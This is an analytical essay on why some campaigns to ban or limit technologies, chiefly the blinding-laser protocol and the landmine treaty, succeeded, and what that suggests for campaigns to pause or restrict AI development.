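# Which campaigns to restrain a technology succeeded, and what they predict for AI safety campaigns

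## What counts as a demand, and what counts as success

Campaigns to restrain a technology are organised efforts to persuade governments, companies or researchers to ban, halt or limit a device, substance or line of research. A medieval church council tried to outlaw the crossbow, but the modern history starts in the 1950s, when scientists and peace groups called for an end to nuclear weapon tests. Later campaigns concerned landmines, lasers built to blind soldiers, gene splicing, genetically modified crops, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and weapons that select their own targets. Since 2023, campaigners worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have made similar requests, for instance that laboratories pause training their most capable models.

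Some campaigns won a treaty that almost everyone follows, others won a treaty that the main military powers declined to join, and a few won no formal agreement but seem to have influenced policy. People who disagree about whether a campaign succeeded are often measuring different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Demands and goals

A demand is the specific act that a campaign asks a named decision-maker to perform. A goal is the wider outcome that the campaign hopes the act will bring about. For example, Human Rights Watch (2016) asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. Its goal was to keep machines from making life-and-death decisions.

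States can meet a demand and still defeat its goal. Before the First World War, they had outlawed only poison gas released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany began its large-scale use of chlorine at Ypres by releasing the gas from canisters, which the rule technically allowed.

Demands also differ in form. A ban forbids a thing, usually its production and possession as well as its use. A moratorium is a temporary halt, ideally with a stated condition for ending it. A freeze stops growth at current levels and lets everyone keep what they have. A limit on use prohibits certain acts, such as bombing undefended towns, but still allows possession. A disclosure rule requires only information. For example, the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions oblige members to be open about the destruction of their stockpiles, but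 don't provide for formal inspections.

The stated condition for ending a moratorium matters. If it ends on a fixed date, its supporters have to win the argument again to renew it, possibly on worse terms. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the renewal came up in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, according to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. The aeroplane had been invented in the meantime.

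A campaign that settles for limits on a weapon's use, rather than a complete ban, may find it easier to get states to sign but harder to get them to comply. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, observes that states may accept limits on the use of a weapon they refuse to ban. They would not give up incendiary weapons, but they did agree to restrict them in areas where civilians are concentrated. However, limits on use have a poor record once fighting starts. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared historical attempts and found that rules allowing aircraft and submarines to attack some targets but not others broke down in wartime, while complete bans on particular weapons held up better. The choice between a ban and limits on use also divides people in the current talks on autonomous weapons, and Transformer's *A false choice risks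 undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" mentality.

### Four outcomes

Suppose residents ask a city council to ban delivery drones from flying over schools, and the council passes the rule. This is adoption, the formal acceptance of a demand in a treaty, law, official guideline or company policy. Two of the city's three drone firms reroute their flights, but the third keeps flying over schools because nobody on the ground can tell whose drone is overhead. Compliance, the actual change in behaviour by those bound by an adopted rule, is partial. A year later a hospital wants to send blood samples by drone, and the council repeals the rule within a month. The rule lacked durability, the capacity to hold when circumstances or incentives change.

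A campaign's counterfactual influence is how much more likely it made an outcome. If the council had an 80 per cent chance of passing the rule without the residents and a 90 per cent chance with them, their counterfactual influence was ten percentage points. The local paper would have reported the vote as a plain victory, but that would not show how much the residents contributed.

Adoption is the easiest of the four to observe, though campaigners and journalists often confuse it with the step before it. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides lawmaking into agenda setting, the drafting of content, passage and implementation, and reports that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. The campaign against autonomous weapons launched on 22 April 2013, and by May 2014 governments were debating a ban under a United Nations (UN) weapons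 convention, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The campaign had reached the agenda stage remarkably quickly, but governments had not adopted a ban.

Scholars use different standards of compliance. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) counts a weapons ban as successful only if states have enacted it and it effectively limits use of the weapon. Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Lamberth, a former associate fellow there, look only for restrained behaviour, so they include tacit restraint, such as the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue anti-satellite weapons, made without a formal agreement. They also think that an agreement's legal status has little bearing on whether states keep it. The balloon declaration of 1907 supports this view because, as Watts notes, it is technically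 still in force but did nothing significant to restrict bombing from the air. Compliance is also a matter of degree, and even the ban on chemical weapons, one of the better-kept rules of war, has had violators.

Judging whether restraint lasts takes a longer view. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as agreements that worked for a time, then collapsed as technology or politics changed. Restraint can also fail by accident. Britain and Germany spared each other's cities at the start of the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. In this kind of restraint, each side holds back only as long as the other does. Several governments made this condition explicit when they accepted the 1925 protocol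 against gas warfare, declaring that it would cease to bind them if another party broke it. Domestic concessions can be just as fragile. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, recounts the argument of the American scholars Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward that authorities grant concessions to quieten disorder and withdraw them once it ends.

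Counterfactual influence is the hardest outcome to establish, because nobody can rerun history without the campaign. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates it as the probability of an event given the protests, minus its probability without them. Harrison puts the difference at 20 to 40 percentage points for President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, and at only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. These are informed guesses by Harrison, who discloses having spent a few hours on each case and having taken part in AI protests. Still, it makes sense that the figure is lower for the treaties, because the further an outcome is from the original protest, the more time other causes have had to intervene.

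Two problems make such estimates even less reliable. First, protest may work by winning over the public or political allies, or it may work only where such support already exists, and either way the campaign's own effect is hard to isolate. Giugni gives the difficulty of attributing causes as one reason sociologists neglected the subject for so long. Second, some technologies go unbuilt without any campaign. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens, including a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb that was never built and an early Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled. Cost, infighting among officials and doubts about feasibility explain many of them. Maas adds that historians probably undercount such cases, because an abandoned project leaves fewer records than a weapon that was used. Comparing famous campaigns can therefore show how they differ from one another,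 but not how often societies hold a technology back.

An indirect success falls between success and failure. Decision-makers refuse a demand as written, but the pressure behind it produces a different restraint. For example, if the city council had rejected the ban on drones over schools but placated the residents by requiring every drone to carry a visible registration number, that disclosure rule would have been an indirect success. Amenta and colleagues report that scholars of protest moved away from "success" as their measure, partly because a movement with far-reaching aims can fail to achieve its stated programme and still win substantial gains.

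Indirect success is easy to claim wrongly, because any restraint that follows a failed campaign can look like its achievement. Amenta and colleagues warn that a group may benefit from changes it did not cause. Governments also make symbolic gestures meant mainly to reassure voters. A claim of indirect success therefore needs evidence that the substitute changes somebody's behaviour and that the campaign helped bring it about.

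### Where the candidate features come from

Three attempts to explain why some weapons rules work and others do not supply most of the ideas worth testing.

Watts reviewed weapons from poison and crossbows to nuclear arms and identified six properties that affected whether states accepted or rejected regulation. The most important is effectiveness, meaning whether a weapon reaches enemies that others cannot and whether it can win battles or wars. Weapons that armies have already deployed widely tend to be hard to ban, though patient campaigning overcame this with landmines. Weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat are also hard to regulate, whereas states readily gave up weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the existing military order, nearly always reach the battlefield regardless of the law. Public notoriety makes regulation more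 likely. States have sometimes accepted early limits on novel weapons and sometimes preferred to wait and see.

Crootof, a legal scholar, asked a narrower question, about bans only, and found eight factors that seem to raise the chance of success:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- armed forces have other means to the same end;
- the ban is clear and narrowly drawn;
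- earlier rules cover the same or similar weapons;
- the public and civil society are engaged;
- enough states commit themselves, including those that make or use the weapon.

Crootof does not weight these or claim that the list is complete. But most failed bans tried to prohibit extremely effective weapons that could, at the time, do something no other weapon could.

Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and grouped the factors into desirability and feasibility. Under desirability, they weighed a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising relations between states. Feasibility covers whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states must take part. The ability to comply is easy to overlook. The law once required submarines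 to surface and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, which exposed the submarines to attack from even lightly armed vessels. Germany at first tried to obey this rule in the First World War, but later stopped.

All three agree that states seldom give up a weapon they find uniquely useful, and that public pressure helps but is not decisive. Decades of protest, for example, have not led the nuclear powers to disarm.

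Their differences matter more for anyone designing a campaign. Watts's criteria describe the weapon, and campaigners can change little about a weapon except its reputation. Crootof's scheme and Scharre and Lamberth's also consider the wording of the rule, which campaigners can choose. Only Scharre and Lamberth's scheme makes verification a separate factor. Crootof at first treated the detection of breaches as a benefit of clear drafting, then listed it separately in Crootof (2015), *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, which has a merged list of twelve factors that also drew on Watts. Scharre and Lamberth count a weapon's disruptiveness as a reason for states to want control, while Watts counts it as a sign that control will fail. Both can be right, since the powers that stand to lose from a new weapon have often tried to ban it and seldom succeeded.

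Findings on exceptions also seem to conflict. Crootof finds that exceptions help, and suggests that the United States might have joined the landmine treaty if other governments had accepted a few. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete prohibitions work best. The two findings are compatible if the rule covers a small class of objects and forbids everything in it.

A more serious weakness is that the criteria come from the same few dozen cases they are meant to explain, and the scholars who proposed them disagree about some of those cases, most clearly chemical weapons. Watts thinks these never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, so the ban on them confirms the rule, while Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations, which makes the ban an exception. Scharre and Lamberth side with Crootof, noting that the mere threat of gas forces soldiers to fight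 in masks, which slows them down. Experts still disagree about the effectiveness of chemical weapons a century after their first large-scale use, so effectiveness will be a rough guide to a technology that is still developing. Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may outweigh anything about the weapon. Forecasts are a fairer test of the criteria, and both Crootof and Watts made one about autonomous weapons. Crootof expected that states would not agree on an effective ban, though they might accept regulation. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought states unlikely to consent to specific rules of any kind in the near future.

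All three schemes concern weapons. Their decision-makers are states, the benefit at stake is military advantage, and the main motive for compliance is fear that an enemy will respond in kind. None of this applies directly to a seed company or a maker of spray cans, which faces no retaliation from rivals for breaking a rule and may lose customers to them by following it. Harrison, looking for precedents for restraining AI, adds questions that weapons researchers have little reason to ask: whether firms, governments or universities are developing the technology, how much money it makes, how strong the industry's lobby is, and what the public would lose by going without it. Harrison also asks whether a "warning shot", an event that demonstrates the danger, has occurred. Both military and commercial considerations apply to AI, since armed forces want it but private companies do most of the development.

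Four features apply to both kinds of technology. A demand has narrow scope if it covers a small, clearly bounded set of devices or acts and allows close substitutes. The value at stake is the advantage that armed forces (military value) or firms (commercial value) believe they would give up by complying. Verifiability is how reliably others can detect a breach by inspection, remote sensing or ordinary observation. The last feature is the number of parties that must comply. By the weapons scholars' reasoning, a demand should do best when its scope is narrow, the value at stake is low, breaches are easy to detect and few parties must comply.

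The ten demands in the table vary widely on all four. The number of parties to the blinding laser protocol is as of July 2024 and comes from The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

| Demand | Addressee | Date of demand | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End nuclear weapon tests | The nuclear powers | From the 1950s | A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests; the full ban of 1996 is not in force |
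| Suspend certain recombinant DNA (gene-splicing) experiments | Fellow researchers | 1974 | Researchers held off; US guidelines followed in 1976 |
| Stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, at first in spray cans | Governments and manufacturers | From the mid-1970s | National bans, then a global phase-out under a 1987 treaty |
| Freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | The United States and the Soviet Union | 1980 | No freeze; arms treaties came later |
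| Ban blinding laser weapons | Members of the UN convention on conventional weapons | From 1986 | Protocol of October 1995, with 110 parties; no known use in war |
| Ban anti-personnel landmines | All states | Early 1990s | Treaty of 1997; major military powers stayed out, and some members have since left |
| Stop approving and selling genetically modified crops | European governments and food companies | Late 1990s | An unofficial European halt to new approvals, which ended in 2004 |
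| Ban fully autonomous weapons | All states | From 2012 | No ban; UN talks continue |
| Pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories | March 2023 | No leading laboratory paused |
| Prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has scientific and public backing | None named; in practice, governments | October 2025 | Pending |

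## Narrow scope: the ban on blinding laser weapons

Of the ten demands in the table, the ban on blinding lasers required states to give up about the least, and they have kept it remarkably well. The negotiating history mostly supports the obvious explanation that a rule is easy to keep when states give up little by keeping it, though the weapon's low military value, the horror of the injury and fortunate timing also helped.

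Narrow scope means that a demand takes little away. It is separate from clarity, which is how easily everyone can recognise the line. "No gas" is a clear rule but a broad one, because it takes away a whole class of weapons. Scharre and Lamberth cite both the gas ban and the laser ban as rules with a clear focal point, an obvious place for all sides to stop, but the gas ban takes far more away from an army. A narrow rule can also be unclear about what it covers.

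A narrow ban can still have a large effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, expected mass-produced blinding lasers to cost no more than rifles and to spread to terrorists and criminals. If that forecast was right, the ban saved the sight of a great many people.

### How the ban came about

Sweden started the campaign. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates the first Swedish proposal to 1973, but the effort that led to a treaty began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to adopt a draft resolution declaring any use of laser weapons against people illegal. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, a few states with an interest in such weapons objected,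 and most of the others thought the idea was science fiction. Sweden tried again at the UN in 1986, 1987 and 1988, without success. A 1988 US Army legal memorandum, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, cited these failures as evidence that states did not want to regulate anti-personnel lasers at all.

The ICRC then gathered evidence, holding four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser engineers, eye specialists, psychologists, military experts and lawyers. One meeting compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents kept arguing that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries took part in a personal capacity. Participants disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but the great majority favoured a specific rule.

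The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from a planned review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. Governments had agreed to the review mainly to tighten the treaty's rules on landmines, and Sweden pressed until the plans also allowed for new protocols. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all. But the review conference was likely to work by consensus, so a single objection could block the proposal.

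The ICRC had meanwhile taken its case to the public with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations of blind people joined the call for a ban. Then two weapons came close to full production. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, exhibited a tripod-mounted laser at an arms fair in the Philippines and claimed in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck recalls that these developments looked discouraging but ended many governments' indifference.

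In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. By Doswald-Beck's account, the report, the press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC prompted the Pentagon to review its policy. In July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry. On 31 August the government signed a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser, but the next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty against them. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) but suspected that the Pentagon had chosen the wording to protect every existing American programme.

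The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September and set aside four half-days for lasers. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle-mounted laser, and on 13 October the conference adopted the protocol. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its device from sale. In January 1998 Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify the protocol, which entered into force six months later, on 30 July.

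### What the text forbids and allows

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. The last clause settles a dispute over "specifically". The French delegation took this word to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The Americans said blinding need only be one purpose among several, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write that into the article. Nobody proposed a definition based on the laser's technical characteristics.

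The same article forbids transferring the weapons to anyone, but not making or stockpiling them. Ten states wanted a ban on production, but four objected that it would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation wanted the term so that the ban would not cover lasers that attack optical equipment. Article 3 also exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, expressly including the use of lasers against optical equipment. But Doswald-Beck points out that some optical equipment has a person looking through it. A laser fired at binoculars blinds the person holding them and does nothing to the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call this incidental, but the text does not settle the question.

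Article 2 deals with all other military lasers. An earlier draft would have prohibited soldiers from deliberately blinding people with any laser. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that the real concern should be the victims. The compromise requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people, including training their forces.

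Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, seriously disabling loss of vision, and sets the threshold at 20/200. A person below that threshold cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. A leading specialist told delegates that this measure came largely from work on cataracts and did not suit a weapon that destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept it because some governments wanted a number for judging breaches.

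The protocol is therefore narrow, and it is clear only in the obvious cases. It prohibits using a laser sold for blinding infantry and allows the use of a rangefinder, but lawyers could argue either way about a laser aimed at gunsights.

Armed forces kept nearly everything they wanted from lasers. They could still use them to measure distances, guide bombs, destroy sensors and dazzle people temporarily. American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq, and Crootof notes that these can often do the same military job as a blinding weapon. Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation, told a 2022 webinar hosted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that the limited scope helped to win over reluctant states. Sweden had already said in a 1994 paper, quoted in Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum to diplomats, *Precedent for Preemption*, that it did not want to restrict laser technology in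 general, because no modern military would accept that. However, the permitted dazzlers are uncomfortably similar to the banned weapons, since any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

### Whether narrowness did the work

The best evidence that scope mattered is that broader proposals failed. Sweden's 1988 proposal covered every use of lasers as anti-personnel weapons. In 1994 the ICRC proposed a ban on blinding as a method of warfare, by any means, and several governments replied that they would accept this only for lasers. In 1995 Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on the use, production and transfer of all "tactical" laser weapons that could blind, with verification, and did not get it. All three proposals concerned much the same injury as the treaty, and the last two came within about a year of it. They differed from it mainly in how much they would have banned.

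A narrow text alone did not win American support. The draft of January 1995 already confined its ban on devices to lasers "primarily designed to blind" and exempted accidents, yet the United States still opposed any protocol. Political pressure on Washington increased between January and September, but the Americans then obtained a narrower text as well, so the two causes are hard to separate. I think the pressure made the United States willing to negotiate, and the narrower wording then allowed it to sign.

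Low military value is the most serious rival explanation. Human Rights Watch reported that by some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical lasers without fully fielding a single system. Gunners could not easily tell whether they had hit anything, smoke and dust weakened the beam, and other precision weapons had overtaken lasers on the main battlefield. A senior Pentagon official said that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Neither source was neutral, since Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and the official was defending a decision already taken. The Army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the rifle-mounted lasers at $85,000 to $100,000 each, so it saw some value in them, but chiefly for use against optical equipment, which the treaty largely left alone. The ban's narrow scope therefore partly explains the low value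 of what it prohibited, because armies could keep the substitutes.

Horror at blinding explains why international law forbids lasers designed to blind people but permits lasers that burn them to death, an anomaly noted in an essay at Just Security, a law and policy site. But horror alone does not explain why states agreed to the ban. Landmines were maiming civilians and had far more public attention, yet the conference that adopted the laser protocol failed to complete its work on mines, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute.

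The timing was also unusually good. In 1986 the weapon seemed too remote to worry about. A few years after 1995, armies might have had thousands in service, along with officers trained to use them. The campaign peaked in the short period after sales leaflets had appeared but before armies had large stockpiles. Experts at the ICRC meetings thought that rich countries would lose their monopoly within 20 or 30 years at most, and the prospect of such rapid spread added to the pressure for a ban.

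### The Hague declarations of 1899

A narrow ban can still fail. In the Hague declarations of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, bullets that expand in the body, or explosives dropped from balloons. Each declaration covered a small class of weapons, but only the one on bullets kept its weapon largely off the battlefield.

The gas declaration is the standard example of a rule defeated by its own technical detail. When France and Britain protested about the canisters at Ypres, Germany replied that the declaration mentioned only projectiles. But Scharre and Lamberth record that Germany had already fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at Neuve-Chapelle and 18,000 tear gas shells at Bolimów. These shells had no useful effect, so they are less well remembered than the canisters. Both sides were soon firing gas shells and had stopped pretending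 to comply. The loophole gave Germany an excuse, but better drafting probably would not have restrained armies that were desperate to break a stalemate and had not yet learned how limited the weapon's value was.

The bullet declaration defines the banned bullet by its effect inside a human body, however it is made. Armies have generally obeyed it, even though police forces and hunters prefer expanding bullets because they stop a target more reliably. In 1868 governments had already renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire small grenades and tracer rounds below that weight, so the limit is obsolete, but they still follow the purpose of the 1868 rule and don't commonly use bullets meant to explode inside a person. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules on a new technology do better when they address a weapon's intent than when they rely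 on technical details that may change.

The laser protocol mostly follows that advice, but a manufacturer can evade a test of purpose by declaring a different purpose. In 1994 US Army lawyers argued that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the rifle-mounted laser, whose effect on people they called "ancillary". The Pentagon cancelled the weapon anyway, giving up more than a strict reading required. Germany, which had far more at stake at Ypres, had insisted on the strictest reading available.

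### Membership and strains

By March 2025 the protocol had 111 parties, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The newest is Trinidad and Tobago. China joined in 1998, Russia in 1999 and Israel in 2000, but the United States did not join until 2009. Overheid.nl's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, shows no withdrawals. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Indonesia are still not parties to the parent convention.

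Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. No confirmed breach has come to light since, although the protocol provides for no inspections. There is more doubt about which lasers the protocol prohibits. Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* describes the limit to "unenhanced vision" as a gap that leaves room for lasers capable of blinding. Hera, Daniel and Miftahur (2026), in *China’s LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV*, ask how far a new Chinese laser weapon meets the protocol's standards. At the 2022 webinar, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that governments had avoided discussing the protocol in depth for fear of reopening the negotiations.

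### What the ban is a precedent for

The laser ban came before wide deployment, as *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) says, but perhaps not before first use. Campaigners value it chiefly as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before anyone uses it, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists claims that Soviet-built lasers blinded Chinese soldiers in the 1970s and that Iraqi lasers injured more than 4,000 Iranians in the 1980s. Many of these reports are uncertain, and some may involve rangefinders, but British warships did carry a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s.

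Human Rights Watch cited the precedent in a 2015 memorandum arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons, and others have since cited it in arguments about AI more generally. The organization said that both kinds of weapon offended public conscience and threatened to spread quickly, and that in both cases critics feared a ban would harm legitimate technology. It argued that the laser protocol had shown this fear to be unfounded, since guided weapons and laser eye surgery had both flourished.

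Crootof replied that the laser ban succeeded because nearly everything favoured it. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and the weapons were not uniquely useful. Of the twelve factors on Crootof's merged list, only public engagement clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Macdonald likewise observed in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017) that autonomous weapons are a much broader category than blinding lasers.

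Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That gives states a reason to want a ban, but Crootof doubted that they would accept one. The laser protocol shows that states sometimes give up a weapon in advance. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up weapons their armies expect to win wars with, because in 1995 hardly anyone expected that of blinding lasers.

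## Military value: the landmine ban and the states that left it

Blinding lasers had barely reached production when governments banned them, but almost every army in the world already stocked anti-personnel mines, small charges that explode when somebody steps on them or catches a tripwire. Campaigners still won a complete ban on these mines in 1997, and most states joined it, but five members left in the winter of 2025–26.

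Armed forces can misjudge a weapon's military value, and their view of it can change even if the weapon doesn't. Throughout the 1990s, campaigners tried to lower the value that governments placed on landmines. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led governments along Russia's borders to value mines more highly again.

### The campaign and the treaty

Armies lay mines mainly to hold ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes two tactical uses: protecting troops from an advancing enemy and channelling that enemy into the fire of other weapons. But the mines stay live after the army leaves, and most of the people who later step on them are civilians.

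In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). They included Human Rights Watch, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity that clears minefields. The campaign asked all states to stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. The ICRC endorsed a total ban in February 1994.

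Governments first took up landmines at the review conference that produced the laser protocol. In autumn 1995 they agreed in principle to widen the existing rules on mines, but many delegations resisted strict limits. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), states usually argued that their own mines should count as lawful or that the rules should change to fit them. A session in January 1996 added modest technical restrictions, and the final session that spring left anti-personnel mines legal. The conference decided by consensus, so the states that valued mines most could block anything stronger.

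Canada then took the issue elsewhere. As Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in October 1996. At its close, he invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Diplomats negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, chiefly to keep its mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Russia and China did not join either. In Ottawa, 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

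Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they may not attach reservations. The ban covers mines that the victim sets off. Armies still have close substitutes, because they may keep anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier watches and fires by hand. However, the treaty required much more of armies than the laser protocol did, because they had to destroy weapons they already owned and had trained their troops to use.

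After the consensus talks ended in spring 1996, negotiations moved to a forum where no state had a veto. Mines did not become much less useful between then and December 1997, when the ban was signed. Without a veto, governments that were ready for a ban could write a strict one, but the states most attached to mines stayed out of it as a result. The campaign still had to persuade enough governments to join for the ban to matter.

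### Lowering the perceived value

In January 1994 the ICRC asked a group of national military experts about mines. They agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and they blamed irregular forces for the civilian casualties. This was a serious obstacle for the campaign, because if armies could not do without mines, evidence of civilian deaths and injuries would not be enough to justify a ban.

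The ICRC could find no systematic study of whether mines worked as well as armies assumed, so it commissioned one. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance. He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. At best they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Soldiers rarely laid them according to the rules, and marking, watching and maintaining a minefield was expensive and endangered the army's own troops. Fences, direct fire and better observation could serve much of the same purpose. In February 1996 serving and retired officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed the conclusions. The Phnom Penh Post's *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"* later reported that top officers from 18 countries had endorsed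 them.

Soldiers had thus given the ICRC two unanimous and nearly opposite verdicts in two years, which suggests that the choice of participants mattered a good deal. The ICRC had also called for a ban two years before it published the study. *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines* (Roy and Friesen 1999), a study from Canada's defence department, reached a more mixed view after Canada had already joined the treaty. Roy and Friesen agreed that mines did not win wars and that a determined attacker could get through. In 1991 Iraq's elaborate minefields failed to slow the coalition's ground attack, partly because Iraqi troops did not patrol and defend them aggressively. But mines made movement difficult for small units and affected the pace of operations. In Vietnam, mines and booby traps caused up to 11 per cent of American deaths in action, compared with less than 4 per cent in the Second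 World War and Korea. Roy and Friesen concluded that a combination of tanks, aircraft, artillery and machine guns could replace mines with no loss of efficiency.

That conclusion is easier for a rich army to accept than for a poor one. Roy and Friesen also noted that mines were cheap, flexible and easy to use, and a small country short of soldiers and aircraft may have no equally cheap replacement. An ICRC review in 2004 did not address this problem. In it, ten officers from eight countries, two of them retired Ukrainians, declared anti-personnel mines as obsolete as the sword, the pike and the horse.

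Campaigners combined the military argument with evidence about the victims. The ICRC had seen growing numbers of mine injuries in its hospitals, and in 1995 it launched a public campaign that, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, had a potential audience of more than 700 million people. The ICRC's 1996 study cited an estimate of 2,000 victims a month. It also compared the price of a mine, about $3, with the $200 to $1,000 needed to remove one. The UN projected that clearing the mines already in the ground would take 1,100 years at the rate of the time.

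Some of these numbers were rough. Two thousand victims a month is about 460 a week, but *Anti-landmines Campaign* (Jaksic, 1996) put the toll at "more than 200" a week. The campaign's case did not depend on the exact total, though. *Antipersonnel mines*, an article in an eye-health journal, explains that campaigners emphasized that mines injure soldiers and civilians alike.

It is unclear how many defence ministries changed their position because of the argument about the military usefulness of landmines. In October 1997 the ICBL and Jody Williams, who coordinated it, won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the committee that chose them credited them with much of the progress towards a ban. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas were not persuaded. The ICRC study was probably most useful to governments that already leaned towards a ban and needed an answer for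 their generals.

### What the treaty achieved

The standard figures come from Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the ICBL, which wants the treaty to succeed. According to Global Rift, the 2026 edition counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two treaty members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

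Two counts show that mine clearance slowed from 2024 to 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives the Monitor's estimate that 22 members cleared 388.3 square kilometres in 2025, 18 per cent less than the year before. Mine Action Review, a separate research project, counted 162.88 square kilometres worldwide, less than half the Monitor's total, and 115,453 mines destroyed, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

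Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Monitor figures reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians, and half of those were children. The total is far below the 24,000 a year implied by the ICRC's monthly figure from the 1990s. But casualties have probably fallen by less than this comparison suggests, because the ICRC figure was an estimate and the 2025 total counts only recorded cases.

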